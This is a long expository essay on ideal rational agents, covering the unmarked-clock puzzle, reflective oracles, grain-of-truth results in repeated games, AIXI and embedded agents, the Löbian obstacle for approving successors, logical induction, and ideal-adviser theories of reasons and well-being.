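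The ideal credences in the clock case are just as bad a guide to whether the minute is odd. In Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now*, somebody offers Chloe two tickets for 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the minute is odd, and the other pays a dollar if it is even. Before looking, she has 50% credence in each and buys neither. If she looks and the hand is at 20, she has 2/3 credence in "odd", so she buys the "odd" ticket, expecting to gain about 7 cents, and loses 60 cents. Whatever minute the hand is at, she buys the losing ticket. She can foresee this, so she should refuse to look, even though looking is free. This contradicts Good's principle about free information.

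Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to an expert if you would rather make any decision with the expert's opinions than with your own, as if you were granting a power of attorney. An earlier paper, Dorst's *Evidence*, had suggested a principle called Trust. In its simplest form, it is

Cr(A | the ideal credence in A is at least t) ≥ t.

If you learn that the ideal agent is at least 70% confident, for example, you should be at least 70% confident too. Dorst and colleagues show that Trust doesn't always guarantee that you would want the expert to decide for you, but their stronger version, Total Trust, does. It applies the same rule to estimates of any quantity, such as the payoff of a bet. They also prove that Total Trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

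The equal-thirds clock violates even simple Trust. Given that the ideal credence in "odd" is at least 2/3, the minute is certainly even. So anyone who accepts Trust as a condition on rational credence has to deny that Chloe's glance supports equal thirds.

One alternative, which Ahmed and Salow consider as an objection, is that the glance supports 80% credence in the true minute and 10% in each neighbour. The odd and even tickets then cause no trouble, because Chloe always buys the winning one. But suppose that somebody offers her a different bet before she looks:

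| Hand at | Payoff | Chloe's estimate after looking |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or 22 | −$40 | −$31.50 |
| 19 or 21 | +$5 | −$0.10 |
| 20 | −$1 | +$0.20 |

At all other minutes the bet pays nothing, and her estimate is negative or zero. So she expects to gain only at minute 20, where she takes the bet and loses a dollar. Someone who hasn't looked yet can trust these credences about any single proposition but not about this bet, so from that person's point of view they satisfy Trust but violate Total Trust.

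Other patterns satisfy both. Suppose the glance supports a credence of 1/3 in the true minute, 1/6 in each neighbour, 1/12 in each of the next two, and half as much with every further minute. (This ignores a tiny correction for wrapping around the dial.) A bet's payoff at any minute then equals five times Chloe's estimate there minus twice her estimate at each neighbouring minute. She takes the bet at the minutes where her estimate is positive, so her total payoff is the sum of the payoffs at those minutes. In that sum, each positive estimate is added five times and subtracted at most four times, and negative estimates at neighbouring minutes only increase the total. The total can't be negative, so she never expects to lose by looking.

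She still has higher-order uncertainty in this version, and Rational Reflection still fails. Her credence in "odd" is 5/9 at odd minutes and 4/9 at even ones, so learning that the ideal credence was 5/9 would make her certain that the minute was odd. An ideal agent can therefore be unsure what its evidence supports and still be a good guide. The mathematics can't settle whether a real glance supports this pattern or equal thirds, because that is a question about perception.

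### Could an ideal agent be unsure what its evidence supports?

Some philosophers think the puzzle rests on a mistake about ideal agents. Dorst lists Michael Titelbaum and Declan Smithies among those who keep a tight connection between people's beliefs and their beliefs about what they should believe, by requiring people to be certain of what they should think.

There is a good case for this view. An ideal agent is certain of every logical truth, and which credences a body of evidence supports looks much like a question of logic. The agent could then be unsure what to believe only if it didn't know what its evidence was. But an ideal Bayesian agent, as usually described, has complete access to its evidence. On this view, the clock example shows that people have limited eyesight and limited insight into their own experience, but nothing about ideal rationality.

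This view can also explain why equal thirds seem right. Suppose that Chloe's visual system produces a reading that is equally likely to be the true minute or either of its neighbours, and that an ideal agent in her place would know the reading exactly. A reading of 20 supports one third each for 19, 20 and 21, so the ideal credence in "odd" is 2/3, as before. But a reading of 20 can now occur with the hand at 19 or 21. If Chloe learns that the ideal credence in "odd" is 2/3, she learns only that the reading was even, and after an even reading the minute is odd two thirds of the time. So Rational Reflection holds, and the "odd" ticket is a good buy at 60 cents.

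The error in this model is random, whereas in the equal-thirds clock the ideal credence in "odd" is on the wrong side of 50% at every minute. McCutcheon (2018) bases an objection to Christensen and Elga on this difference in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, arguing that ideal agents are subject only to random error.

Christensen finds something odd in the clock case. A doctor should be only 80% confident that a patient has hepatitis if 20% of patients with the same symptoms don't have it. But Chloe's exact visual experience occurs at only one position of the hand, so it isn't obvious why she shouldn't be certain where the hand is. He answers that she might misinterpret the experience. Even if she never makes such mistakes, she has no grounds for being certain that she doesn't.

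Williamson argues that positions Chloe can't tell apart might still look different to her, in ways she can't distinguish, though his critics assume they must look the same. If so, replacing the hand with an inner reading leaves the same problem, since she may be unable to tell a reading of 20 from a reading of 21. Perfect logic wouldn't help her, because the people in his model are already logically omniscient.

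Elga argues that even a perfectly rational person can have reason to doubt his own rationality. In his example, Bill is a pilot who reasons flawlessly. Ground control warns him that there is a 99% chance he is about to run short of oxygen, which would make his credences slightly irrational without his noticing. His oxygen in fact stays normal, but he would be overconfident if he were certain of that, so he should be unsure whether his credences are rational.

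Defenders of certainty can reply with a distinction from *Higher-Order Evidence* (Dorst 2020) between evidence about whether someone responds reliably to evidence and evidence about what the evidence supports. The warning is of the first kind, so perhaps Bill could be sure which credences are right and unsure only whether he has them. This seems possible only if he can find the right credences by a method that a lack of oxygen wouldn't affect, and a person has no such method.

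Disagreement provides another argument for being unsure what your evidence supports. Dorst imagines you and Disa looking at two spoons and judging which is longer. You have the same evidence and know it, but you are confident that the top one is longer and she isn't. If you were certain that the evidence supported confidence, you would conclude that Disa had misjudged it, and her opinion would give you no reason to reconsider. Dorst thinks you should take her seriously, so you shouldn't be certain. An opponent can answer that an ideal agent should ignore Disa, and that only people who might be mistaken need to listen to her.

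Much of this dispute seems to be about which agent we have in mind. If we stipulate that the ideal agent has complete access to its evidence, it can't be in Chloe's position, and Titelbaum and Smithies are right about it. But such an agent is a poor model for Chloe. If the equal-thirds description of her glance is correct, an agent that knew exactly what the glance had ruled out would know that the hand was at 20. Telling her to believe what it believes means telling her to be certain of the right minute, which she has no way to do. Dorst explicitly aims instead for a simplified model of how people like us ought to think. Christensen leaves open the less comfortable conclusion that a person in Chloe's position may have to violate some reasonable ideal whatever she believes.

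### Asking the question without knowing your evidence

Someone who asks what an ideal agent would believe given her evidence therefore has to decide how much the agent knows about that evidence. It might know everything her senses and memory have registered, or only what she can make out herself. If it knows more than she does, she has to treat its opinion as an unknown whose value depends on which body of evidence she has.

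In many cases she can then just take the average. Suppose that a tired doctor looked at a test strip for the disease with the 1% base rate an hour ago, and is 60% sure that it showed a line. An agent that remembered the strip perfectly would have a credence of 15% that the patient is ill if there was a line, and 0.1% if there wasn't. Her own credence should be about

(0.6 × 15.4%) + (0.4 × 0.1%) ≈ 9.3%.

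This is just below the 10% threshold, so she shouldn't treat based on what she remembers. Looking at the strip again would let her treat only if there was a line, which would reduce her expected loss by about 0.3, on a scale where treatment counts as a loss of 1.

Averaging works here because the agent's credence depends on the strip, and the agent has already taken the strip into account. If she learned that its credence was 15%, she would learn that there was a line, but nothing about the patient that the agent didn't know. Averaging fails for Chloe because the ideal agent in her case doesn't know exactly what its evidence is. If Chloe learned the agent's credence in "odd", she would know more about the hand than the agent does.

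So before a reasoner copies or averages the opinions of an ideal agent, it is worth asking whether the agent would change its mind about the question if it learned that its own credence was the ideal one. If it wouldn't, Rational Reflection gives the right answer. Otherwise she needs the agent's revised credence, which may be much harder to work out. The same applies when she is uncertain about her own motives or future acts, which can also be part of her evidence.

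Sometimes Chloe can avoid the problem by asking a less precise question. When the hand is at 20, she can't rule out 19 or 21, but at all three positions the ideal agent would be certain that the hand was between 15 and 25. She can share that certainty without knowing exactly what her glance ruled out. But if the question is whether the minute is odd, the ideal credence could be 1/3 or 2/3, and these would favor opposite bets at even odds.

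## An ideal agent that has to predict itself and its equals

In Chloe's case, the ideal credence was evidence about the clock. An agent that predicts its own acts can face a worse problem, because the act may depend on the prediction.

Suppose a robot at a fork in a path contains a predictor, which gives a probability that the robot will go left. The robot goes left exactly when this probability is below 50%. At 30% it is certain to go left, and at 50% or 60% it is certain to go right, so the prediction is always wrong by at least 50 percentage points. More computing power doesn't help, because the robot follows the same rule however the predictor computes the probability.

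An outside observer with a copy of the robot's program could easily predict it, as long as the robot never learned of the prediction. But an ideal Bayesian agent is supposed to see every consequence of its beliefs, which may include beliefs about its own program. Two equally capable agents face a similar problem when each tries to predict the other.

### A predictor that answers at random

Suppose the robot instead asks its predictor a yes-or-no question: "Is the probability that I go left above 50%?" It goes right if the answer is yes and left if it is no. A predictor that always answers yes is wrong, since the robot then always goes right, and one that always answers no is wrong too. But if the predictor gives each answer half the time, the probability that the robot goes left is exactly 50%, so the predictor never says yes when the probability is below 50% or no when it is above.

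*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) generalized this escape. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer. A reflective oracle takes a number p and a program that outputs 0 or 1. It must answer yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and no if that probability is below p. It may answer at random only when the probability equals p. The program may consult the same oracle, even about itself.

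The random answers needn't be evenly split. If the robot asks whether its probability of going left is above 30%, and again does the opposite of what the oracle says, the oracle has to say yes 70% of the time. The robot then goes left the other 30% of the time, which is the only consistent result. By asking about other values of p, the robot can estimate this probability as precisely as it likes, but it can never establish that the probability is exactly 30%, which it would need to know to contradict the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

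In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins a dollar if the choices match, and Bob wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited time, and each knows the other's code. If Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation ever finishes. Alice and Bob couldn't both predict each other correctly in any case, since each would then win every round, and a round has only one winner.

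With a reflective oracle, each player can choose by asking one question. Let u(heads) and u(tails) be Alice's expected winnings in dollars. She describes a coin that lands on 1 with probability

(u(heads) − u(tails) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is above 1/2. If Bob were going to play heads 70% of the time, her expected winnings would be 0.7 for heads and 0.3 for tails, the coin's probability would be 0.7, and she would always play heads. But then Bob would always play tails, so the 70% can't be right. The answers are consistent only if both players choose heads half the time.

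This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for each Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. Some games have several equilibria. For example, two drivers who only want to keep to the same side of the road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right. Someone who knows that both drivers are ideal and use the same oracle still can't predict which side they will choose without knowing which oracle it is.

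No computer can calculate a reflective oracle's answers. If the robot could calculate how likely the oracle was to say yes, it could always do the opposite of the likelier answer, which would bring back the original contradiction. But *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its estimate of each answer so that the estimates approach the right one, although nobody can tell how close they are at any given time. The program starts with a rough oracle for one question, then extends it to two questions with finer probabilities, and so on. At each stage it runs the programs concerned for a limited number of steps and looks for contradictions. If every extension leads to a contradiction, it backtracks.

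### A prior that covers your opponent

So far Alice and Bob have known each other's programs. An ideal Bayesian who plays a stranger has only a prior over the stranger's strategies. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesians who play the same game against each other forever. Each player knows her own payoffs, sees everyone's moves, and always makes the best reply given her beliefs. They proved that the players eventually predict one another well and play close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use.

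This condition is easy to meet in some small cases. Suppose two players repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma in which they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each thinks the other will cooperate until some particular round, or until somebody defects, and then defect for ever. If Alice is fairly sure that Bob will first defect in round 10, her best reply is to defect from round 9. Bob's prior includes that strategy among those he considers possible.

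Leike and colleagues point out that this no longer holds if the list also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Alice's best reply may then be to defect once and later try to restore cooperation in case Bob is playing tit-for-tat, but no strategy on the list does that.

Suppose Alice and Bob play repeated matching pennies, and each expects the other to repeat some fixed pattern of heads and tails. Alice's best reply is to work out which patterns fit Bob's moves so far and match the move they make most likely. But this strategy isn't a fixed pattern, because it depends on what Bob does, so Bob's prior gives it no weight. We could add her strategy to his prior, but that would change his best reply, which her prior might not cover. Starting with every computable strategy doesn't solve the problem either, because the best reply to a prior as broad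 as the Solomonoff prior isn't computable, and the prior covers only computable strategies.

John Nachbar proved in 1997 that a wide range of attempts to solve this must fail. His argument is easiest to see if the players never randomise. Suppose the set of strategies each player considers possible includes Alice's own, along with simple variations on every strategy in the set, such as swapping heads and tails. Then it includes the strategy of working out what Alice will do and doing the opposite. If Bob played this way, he would win every round. Alice therefore can't learn to predict every strategy in the set, because she would then learn to predict this one and start winning.

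Leike and colleagues found a large set of strategies that includes best replies to priors over the set itself. The set contains every strategy that a program can carry out with coin flips and a given reflective oracle, so all computable strategies are in it. The best replies are in it too, because an agent can find one by using the oracle to compare its options. Nachbar's result doesn't rule this out, because his proof assumes that every randomised strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart, also in the set, that only makes moves the randomised one makes with at least some fixed probability. Some strategies that use the oracle have no such counterpart in the set.

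The 2016 paper concentrated on players who don't know what game they are in. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024; released online in August 2025) supplies the missing proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original case, where the players know the game. It constructs a single strategy, ζ, that belongs to the set and gives every course of play at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it. A player who models her opponent as ζ therefore has a grain of truth whichever strategy in the set he uses. She doesn't need to know that he is a Bayesian, as the 2016 paper had claimed. The strategies remain limit-computable in games with more than two moves.

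In matching pennies, the players end up close to the 50:50 equilibrium if they care almost entirely about the current round. This is surprising, because a Bayesian never needs to randomise. It happens because when Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to play heads or tails, both of her moves are best replies, and the oracle may choose between them at random.

Exact ties like this seem fragile. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that if we change every payoff by a small random amount, the players will almost never face an exact tie, and they will then fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theorem doesn't allow changes by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two moves exactly equal in value. This answers the mathematical objection, but it makes the result less plausible as a description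 of real players, because nothing adjusts their beliefs so precisely.

All the players must also use the same reflective oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of one mind. The assumption plays part of the role that the common prior played in Aumann's theorem, and it raises a similar question about where the shared starting point comes from.

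### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth is not enough for agents to approach an equilibrium if they also have to learn what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example with two players who don't know that they are playing matching pennies, or even that another player exists. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but both have dogmatic priors, like the agent that kept pressing the left button, so neither tries another strategy and they never approach an equilibrium.

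Thompson sampling avoids this. The agent picks a hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if every player does this, the probability that each is playing almost the best reply approaches one in any computable game (proofs in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*). But a Thompson sampler is not an ideal Bayesian agent, since it often doesn't choose the act with the highest expected utility. The forum post *attacking the grain of truth problem using bayes savage* calls the result significant progress because it shows that the problem can be solved, but notes how much a Thompson sampler has to sacrifice before it converges.

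### AIXI and Self-AIXI

AIXI, the agent whose prior covers all computable environments, is the standard model of an ideal Bayesian that acts. At each step it chooses an action a and then receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward. If h is the history so far, it predicts the next percept by averaging over environments ν:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a)

Here w(ν | h) is AIXI's posterior credence in ν. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, weighting later rewards less and assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step.

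AIXI's actions are inputs to this formula. It plans its future actions but has no credences about which ones it will take. Its prior doesn't include AIXI itself, so its predictions may never become accurate in an environment that contains another AIXI.

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which adds a second average over the policies it might be following. It uses this self-model to predict its own later actions, then takes the action that would be best now if it went on to act as predicted. This resembles how some game-playing programs learn, by looking a few moves ahead and training a network to predict the result of the search.

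Suppose that in each round Self-AIXI can either take 1 point or go on to a second choice, between 0 points and 3 points. AIXI would go on and take the 3 points. If Self-AIXI's self-model gives only a 20% chance that it would take the 3 points, it values going on at 0.6 points and takes the 1 point instead. The self-model is wrong, because Self-AIXI would take the 3 points if it reached the second choice, but it may never learn this if it never gets there.

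Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI under certain conditions. One is that the policies it considers include the one it actually follows, which is called having a grain of truth about itself. Catt and colleagues didn't construct a set of policies that meets this condition, but Wyeth and colleagues did, using reflective oracles. Another condition is that Self-AIXI is "reasonable off-policy", which roughly concerns how it would act in situations that its own choices prevent. According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that this holds for any choice of policies and environments.

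### Agents that are part of what they predict

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines them. The paper's embedded Bayesian agent has a single prior over "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent updates on both, so its own actions can be evidence about what another similar agent will do.

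This matters in a one-round prisoner's dilemma against a possible copy of oneself. Suppose that the agent has a credence of q that Bob is a copy who will make the same choice. If Bob is not a copy, he cooperates with probability c whatever the agent does. With the payoffs above, and if its choice doesn't affect q, the agent expects:

| Act | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2q + 2c(1 − q) |
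| Defect | q + (1 + 2c)(1 − q) |

Cooperating is better by 2q − 1 points, so the agent cooperates if it is more than 50% sure that Bob is a copy, whatever the value of c.

This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what you would expect to happen on learning that you had done it. Causal decision theory, which the agents of Fallenstein and colleagues use, counts only what the act brings about. An agent that follows it defects even when it is certain that the other agent is its copy, because defecting doesn't cause the copy to defect. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential version partly because it allows more cooperation and because current AI models also estimate conditional probabilities. These are good reasons to study such agents, but they won't convince anyone who thinks that an ideal agent would defect. To predict whether two ideal agents that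 are copies of each other will cooperate, a predictor also needs to know which decision theory they use.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior that favours simple universes will also favour ones with similar agents. Suppose that it takes 100 bits to describe each of two different agents, but only 110 bits to describe one agent and say that there are two of it. The universe with identical agents then gets a weight of about 2^−110, and the one with different agents gets about 2^−200. The weight also limits prediction error. If the true universe has a weight of w, the agent's expected total error is at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long it runs. That limit is 110 bits in the universe with identical agents and 200 bits in the other, but the actual errors may be much smaller and need not differ.

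The agent's predictions converge to the truth if its prior has a grain of truth, which here means that it covers the whole universe, including the agent's own policy. A weather forecaster can widen her prior until it covers the truth without changing the weather, but widening an embedded agent's prior may change how it acts, and therefore change the universe that the prior has to cover. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem by extending reflective oracles and proving the existence of a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

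To choose its acts this way, the agent also needs a "grain of uncertainty", a positive probability for every possible history. Otherwise it couldn't predict what would follow an act it was certain not to perform.

Even when both conditions hold, the agents may not play well together. In repeated games, they come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs. These beliefs become accurate about what actually happens, but may stay wrong about what would have happened otherwise. Two agents might cooperate forever because each thinks the other would match any defection, though neither has ever tested this. The agents' beliefs about how similar they are become accurate only under further conditions.

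### Approving a successor

More capable agents are harder to predict than equals. An agent may have to decide whether to create a more capable successor or upgrade itself. By Vinge's principle, it can't work out exactly what the successor will do, so it has to approve the successor on more general grounds. Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection.

Suppose that a program performs an act only if it can prove in a formal system T that the act is safe. T could be the standard axioms of arithmetic together with a description of the program's surroundings. One act available to the program is to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. Before building it, the program needs to prove, for every act b, that if T proves b is safe, then b is safe.

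Anyone who trusts T would accept this. But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves "if T proves S, then S" for some statement S, then T also proves S. So the program can show that its successor's proofs are reliable only if T already proves that every act is safe, including setting fire to the laboratory, and a trustworthy T doesn't prove that.

Löb's proof uses a statement that refers to itself, as the robot did. Let L be the statement "if T proves L, then S", and suppose that T proves "if T proves S, then S". We can now reason inside T. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, and so T proves S. By our supposition, S is then true. So if T proves L, then S, which is L itself. T therefore proves L, and so T proves S.

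In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. The program can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor's own successor then has to use a still weaker system. To allow for ten generations, the first program would need a system ten steps above the last one's.

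People trust chess programs because of their record, without needing a proof, and a builder could likewise rely on a successor's record in tests. But tests leave some probability of failure, and the Go program KataGo had a weakness that its long record of wins didn't reveal. An agent could try to become more confident by reasoning about its successor's design, but the Löbian obstacle makes this harder.

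### Logical induction

An agent that uses probabilities in place of proofs can avoid some of these problems. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day as it computes more. Each day's work is finite, so the program is computable, unlike AIXI. It also isn't logically omniscient, so it can assign a probability of 10% to a remote digit of π being a 7 until it has time to compute the digit.

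The design extends the Dutch book argument. It treats the program's credences as prices, so if the program's credence in a statement is 30%, traders can buy or sell a ticket for 30 cents that pays a dollar if the statement is true. An ideal Bayesian's prices never allow a sure profit. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no polynomial-time trader can make an unlimited profit while risking a limited amount, so prices may be inconsistent for a while.

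The robot at the fork no longer causes a contradiction. Suppose the program considers a new statement every day, "today's price of this ticket is below 50 cents". If the price were 40 cents, the statement would be true, and a trader could buy the ticket and gain 60 cents. If the price were 60 cents, the statement would be false, and a trader could profit by selling. Over time, such traders push the price closer and closer to 50 cents. The rules require trades to vary smoothly with prices, so a trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling as the price crosses 50 cents. This restriction serves a similar purpose to the oracle's random answers.

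The program also learns to trust its future self. Roughly, on the supposition that its credence in some statement will be above 90% next year, its credence in that statement now is at least about 90%. This is an approximate version of the Trust principle from the unmarked clock. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the program never proves that its future credences are reliable. For any given proof length, the program also becomes confident that its axioms lead to no contradiction within that length, although it can't prove that they never do.

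These guarantees hold in the long run, but they set no limit on how many days the program's credences take to become reliable, and the published algorithm is far too slow to use. The self-trust applies only to later versions of the same program, so it gives no reason to approve a successor with a different design. It also covers only beliefs, and someone approving a successor needs to know what it will do. Logical induction doesn't include a theory of choice, and the traders can't correct a credence about what would have happened if the program had acted differently, because nobody settles those bets.

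### Can you predict a choice while you are making it?

Self-AIXI and the embedded agents have credences about their own acts. Some philosophers think an agent can't have such credences while it is deciding. Isaac Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction, and Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between.

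One of their arguments is about bets. Suppose Ann is choosing between tea and coffee, and would pay 10 cents extra for coffee. Somebody offers to sell her a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if she orders tea. She buys it, orders tea and is 30 cents better off. Her purchase doesn't show how likely she thought she was to order tea, because the ticket changed her choice.

Levi also argued that such credences would leave the agent nothing to decide. If Ann knows that she is rational and that coffee is the better option, she can be certain that she won't order tea. But then tea isn't a real option for her, and there is no point in comparing it with coffee. Spohn argued that the agent doesn't need these credences to decide, since the expected utility of ordering tea depends on what would happen if she ordered it, not on how likely she is to order it.

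James Joyce and Alan Hájek defend credences about one's own choices. The betting argument shows that bets are a bad way to measure these credences, but the credences can still exist. A bet on whether a person will finish a report by Friday can also affect whether she finishes it, yet people have credences about such things. Joyce argues that an agent may be entitled to believe that she will do something because believing it is part of deciding to do it. Ann orders coffee nine times out of ten. It would be odd if, on her way to the café, she had a 90% credence that she would order coffee, lost it when she opened the menu, and got it back when she put the menu down.

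The defenders seem to be right that people have such credences and use them. Ann may need to predict whether she will go running tomorrow before she can decide whether to buy shoes today. Levi's second argument is harder to dismiss, because it applies best to an ideal agent, which has no doubts about its own reasoning. If the agent were certain that it would order coffee, calculating the expected utility of tea, given that it orders tea, would involve dividing by zero. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring a grain of uncertainty, so that the agent never becomes completely certain. Causal decision theorists can instead ask what would happen if something made the agent order tea, and the answer doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to do so.

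The formal models show that neither side's view leads to an incoherent agent. AIXI has no credences about its own acts, as Spohn recommended. The embedded agent has them, but its ideal version ignores its self-model when comparing its options. A version that plans only one step ahead uses the self-model to evaluate what happens after that step. So an agent's credences about its later choices can affect its present choice, even if its credences about the present choice play no direct part in that choice.

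### Limits that more computation doesn't remove

A deterministic predictor can't be right about an agent that reads its prediction and does the opposite, however much time it has. An agent can be powerful enough to predict all weaker agents, but no amount of power lets it predict all its equals with certainty. For example, a halting oracle can tell whether any ordinary program ever stops, so a machine with one can predict every ordinary program. But as Fallenstein and colleagues note, that machine can't in general predict other machines with the same oracle.

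Löb's theorem also holds however long an agent searches for proofs. With unlimited time, the agent could check a finite list of its successor's acts one by one, but it would then have little need for a successor. The agent can't decide between hypotheses that fit the data equally well by thinking longer, even if they disagree about an act that nobody has tried.

Despite these limits, a finite reasoner can predict some things about ideal agents. If Alice and Bob share a reflective oracle and know each other's programs, nobody can reliably predict their next move in matching pennies. But anyone who knows the rules can work out that each will play heads half the time, and more computing power would not improve the forecast of the next move.

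## Doing what your ideal self would do: the defeated squash player

Before buying running shoes, Ann wanted to know whether she would go running. She could have asked instead what a perfectly rational version of herself would do. That version would buy the shoes and run in them every morning, but if the real Ann bought them too, she might leave them in the cupboard.

The best-known example of this problem builds on a case in *Free Agency* (1975), where the philosopher Gary Watson described a squash player who suffers a humiliating defeat and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Michael Smith added an ideal version of the player, and Tubert (2016) retells the example in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*. A fully rational player would walk over and shake the winner's hand. The real player is so angry that he will hit the winner if he walks over, so he should leave the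 court and calm down, which the ideal player has no need to do.

### Copying the ideal self or taking its advice

Smith distinguishes two ways of using an ideal self. On the example model, you have reason to do what your ideal self would do in your circumstances. On the advice model, you have reason to do what your ideal self would want you to do, given what you are actually like. If the squash player follows the example, he crosses the court, and if he follows the advice, he goes to the changing room. Overton (1996), reviewing one of Smith's papers, supports the advice model by arguing that I would be foolish to imitate my better self, who stays calm when I am tense and so can do things that I can't.

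The two models often give the same result. Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink from a glass that actually contains petrol. His fully informed self would not drink it and would not want him to. The models give different results when someone has a reason to act only because he falls short of the ideal. A person who wants to see a film has a reason to look up when it starts. His fully informed self already knows, so copying that self would mean not looking.

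In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) gives a self-control case in which a man wants only to have as much pleasure and as little pain as he can. Eating an apple would bring him 10 units of pleasure in the long run, and eating a chocolate would bring him 7. His ideal self eats the apple. But the real man finds the chocolate so tempting that he can choose the apple only by pinching himself. If the pain of the pinch offsets 2 units of pleasure, the apple is worth 8 and his ideal self still recommends it. If the pain offsets 5 units, the apple is worth only 5 and his ideal self recommends the chocolate.

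The adviser can't take all of a person's desires as given, or it would have to respect the wish of the man in Williams's example to drink the petrol. Tubert proposes that it correct the desires that the person reached by reasoning from other desires, such as wanting the number 5 bus because it goes to the beach. It takes the person's abilities and other desires as given. This explains why Williams's man has a reason to go and buy gin.

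Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, defends the example model and objects that the advice model connects reasons with advice, when it should connect them with motivation. The calm player has no anger to cool, and the angry one may not see any reason to leave, so the supposed reason may not move either of them. Tubert replies that a reason only has to be capable of moving the real player, and this one is, because he could leave on seeing that he is about to lose control. This is a good answer to a question about what reasons are, but it doesn't help a player who can't see what his adviser would say.

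Advice of this kind may also make excuses too easy. In 1986, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed the case of Professor Procrastinate, the best person to review a certain book. If he accepts the editor's request, he will keep putting off the review and never write it, so they argued that he ought to decline. Many people find this too lenient, because he could write the review if he chose to. The squash player's case is clearer, since he can't control himself. Someone who relies on a prediction of his own weakness should ask whether he could act better if he chose to.

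### What the player has to predict

Suppose that a handshake is worth 1 to the player, leaving is worth 0, and hitting the winner is worth −100. If h is the probability that he hits the winner once he walks over, the expected utility of walking over is

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−100) = 1 − 101h.

The ideal player's h is zero, so he walks over. The adviser recommends that the real player leave if his h is above 1/101 (just under 1%).

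The player can therefore predict the advice without simulating his adviser exactly. He needs to know whether h is above 1%, and a man shaking with rage can probably tell that it is. But a player who is only irritated might put his h at half a percent when it is 2%, and get the advice wrong even if he reasoned perfectly from there. He also needs to know what his adviser would care about. The figures here are for an adviser that cares a hundred times as much about avoiding a blow as about a friendly gesture.

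### Is there one ideal self to ask?

Several philosophers have gone further and used an ideal adviser to define what is good for a person. On these theories, something is good for you if a fully informed and rational version of you would want you to have it. Peter Railton defended such a theory in 1986.

David Sobel raised four objections in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). A 2013 article co-written by crazy88, a LessWrong user, describes them and discusses possible replies. The article is concerned with Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

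Sobel's first objection is that there are too many voices. What you care about changes during your life, so your ideal self at 20 may give different advice from your ideal self at 60. Picking one of them seems arbitrary, and to combine them we need to know how much weight each should get. The article suggests using Bostrom's idea of a parliament, in which many idealised versions of you vote and trade with one another. This gives a single answer, but somebody still has to decide which versions to include.

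The next two objections concern experience. Sobel argues that you can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can keep you from experiencing another as you otherwise would. An adviser might therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and remember them all at the end. Sobel doubts that the adviser could then judge each life fairly, and suggests that the process might drive it mad. The parliament avoids this because no member has to live more than one life, but then no member can compare all the lives either.

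Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises a related problem. To appreciate what a life is like for the person living it, you need some of that person's traits, and the traits that help you appreciate one life may keep you from appreciating another. One person can't easily have the traits of both a quiet, devout person and a restless adventurer. Even if someone did manage to take in every perspective, it isn't clear that she would still be you, or why her preferences should determine what is good for you. One reply is that most advice requires much less than this. The squash player's adviser only has to compare two ways of spending the next five minutes.

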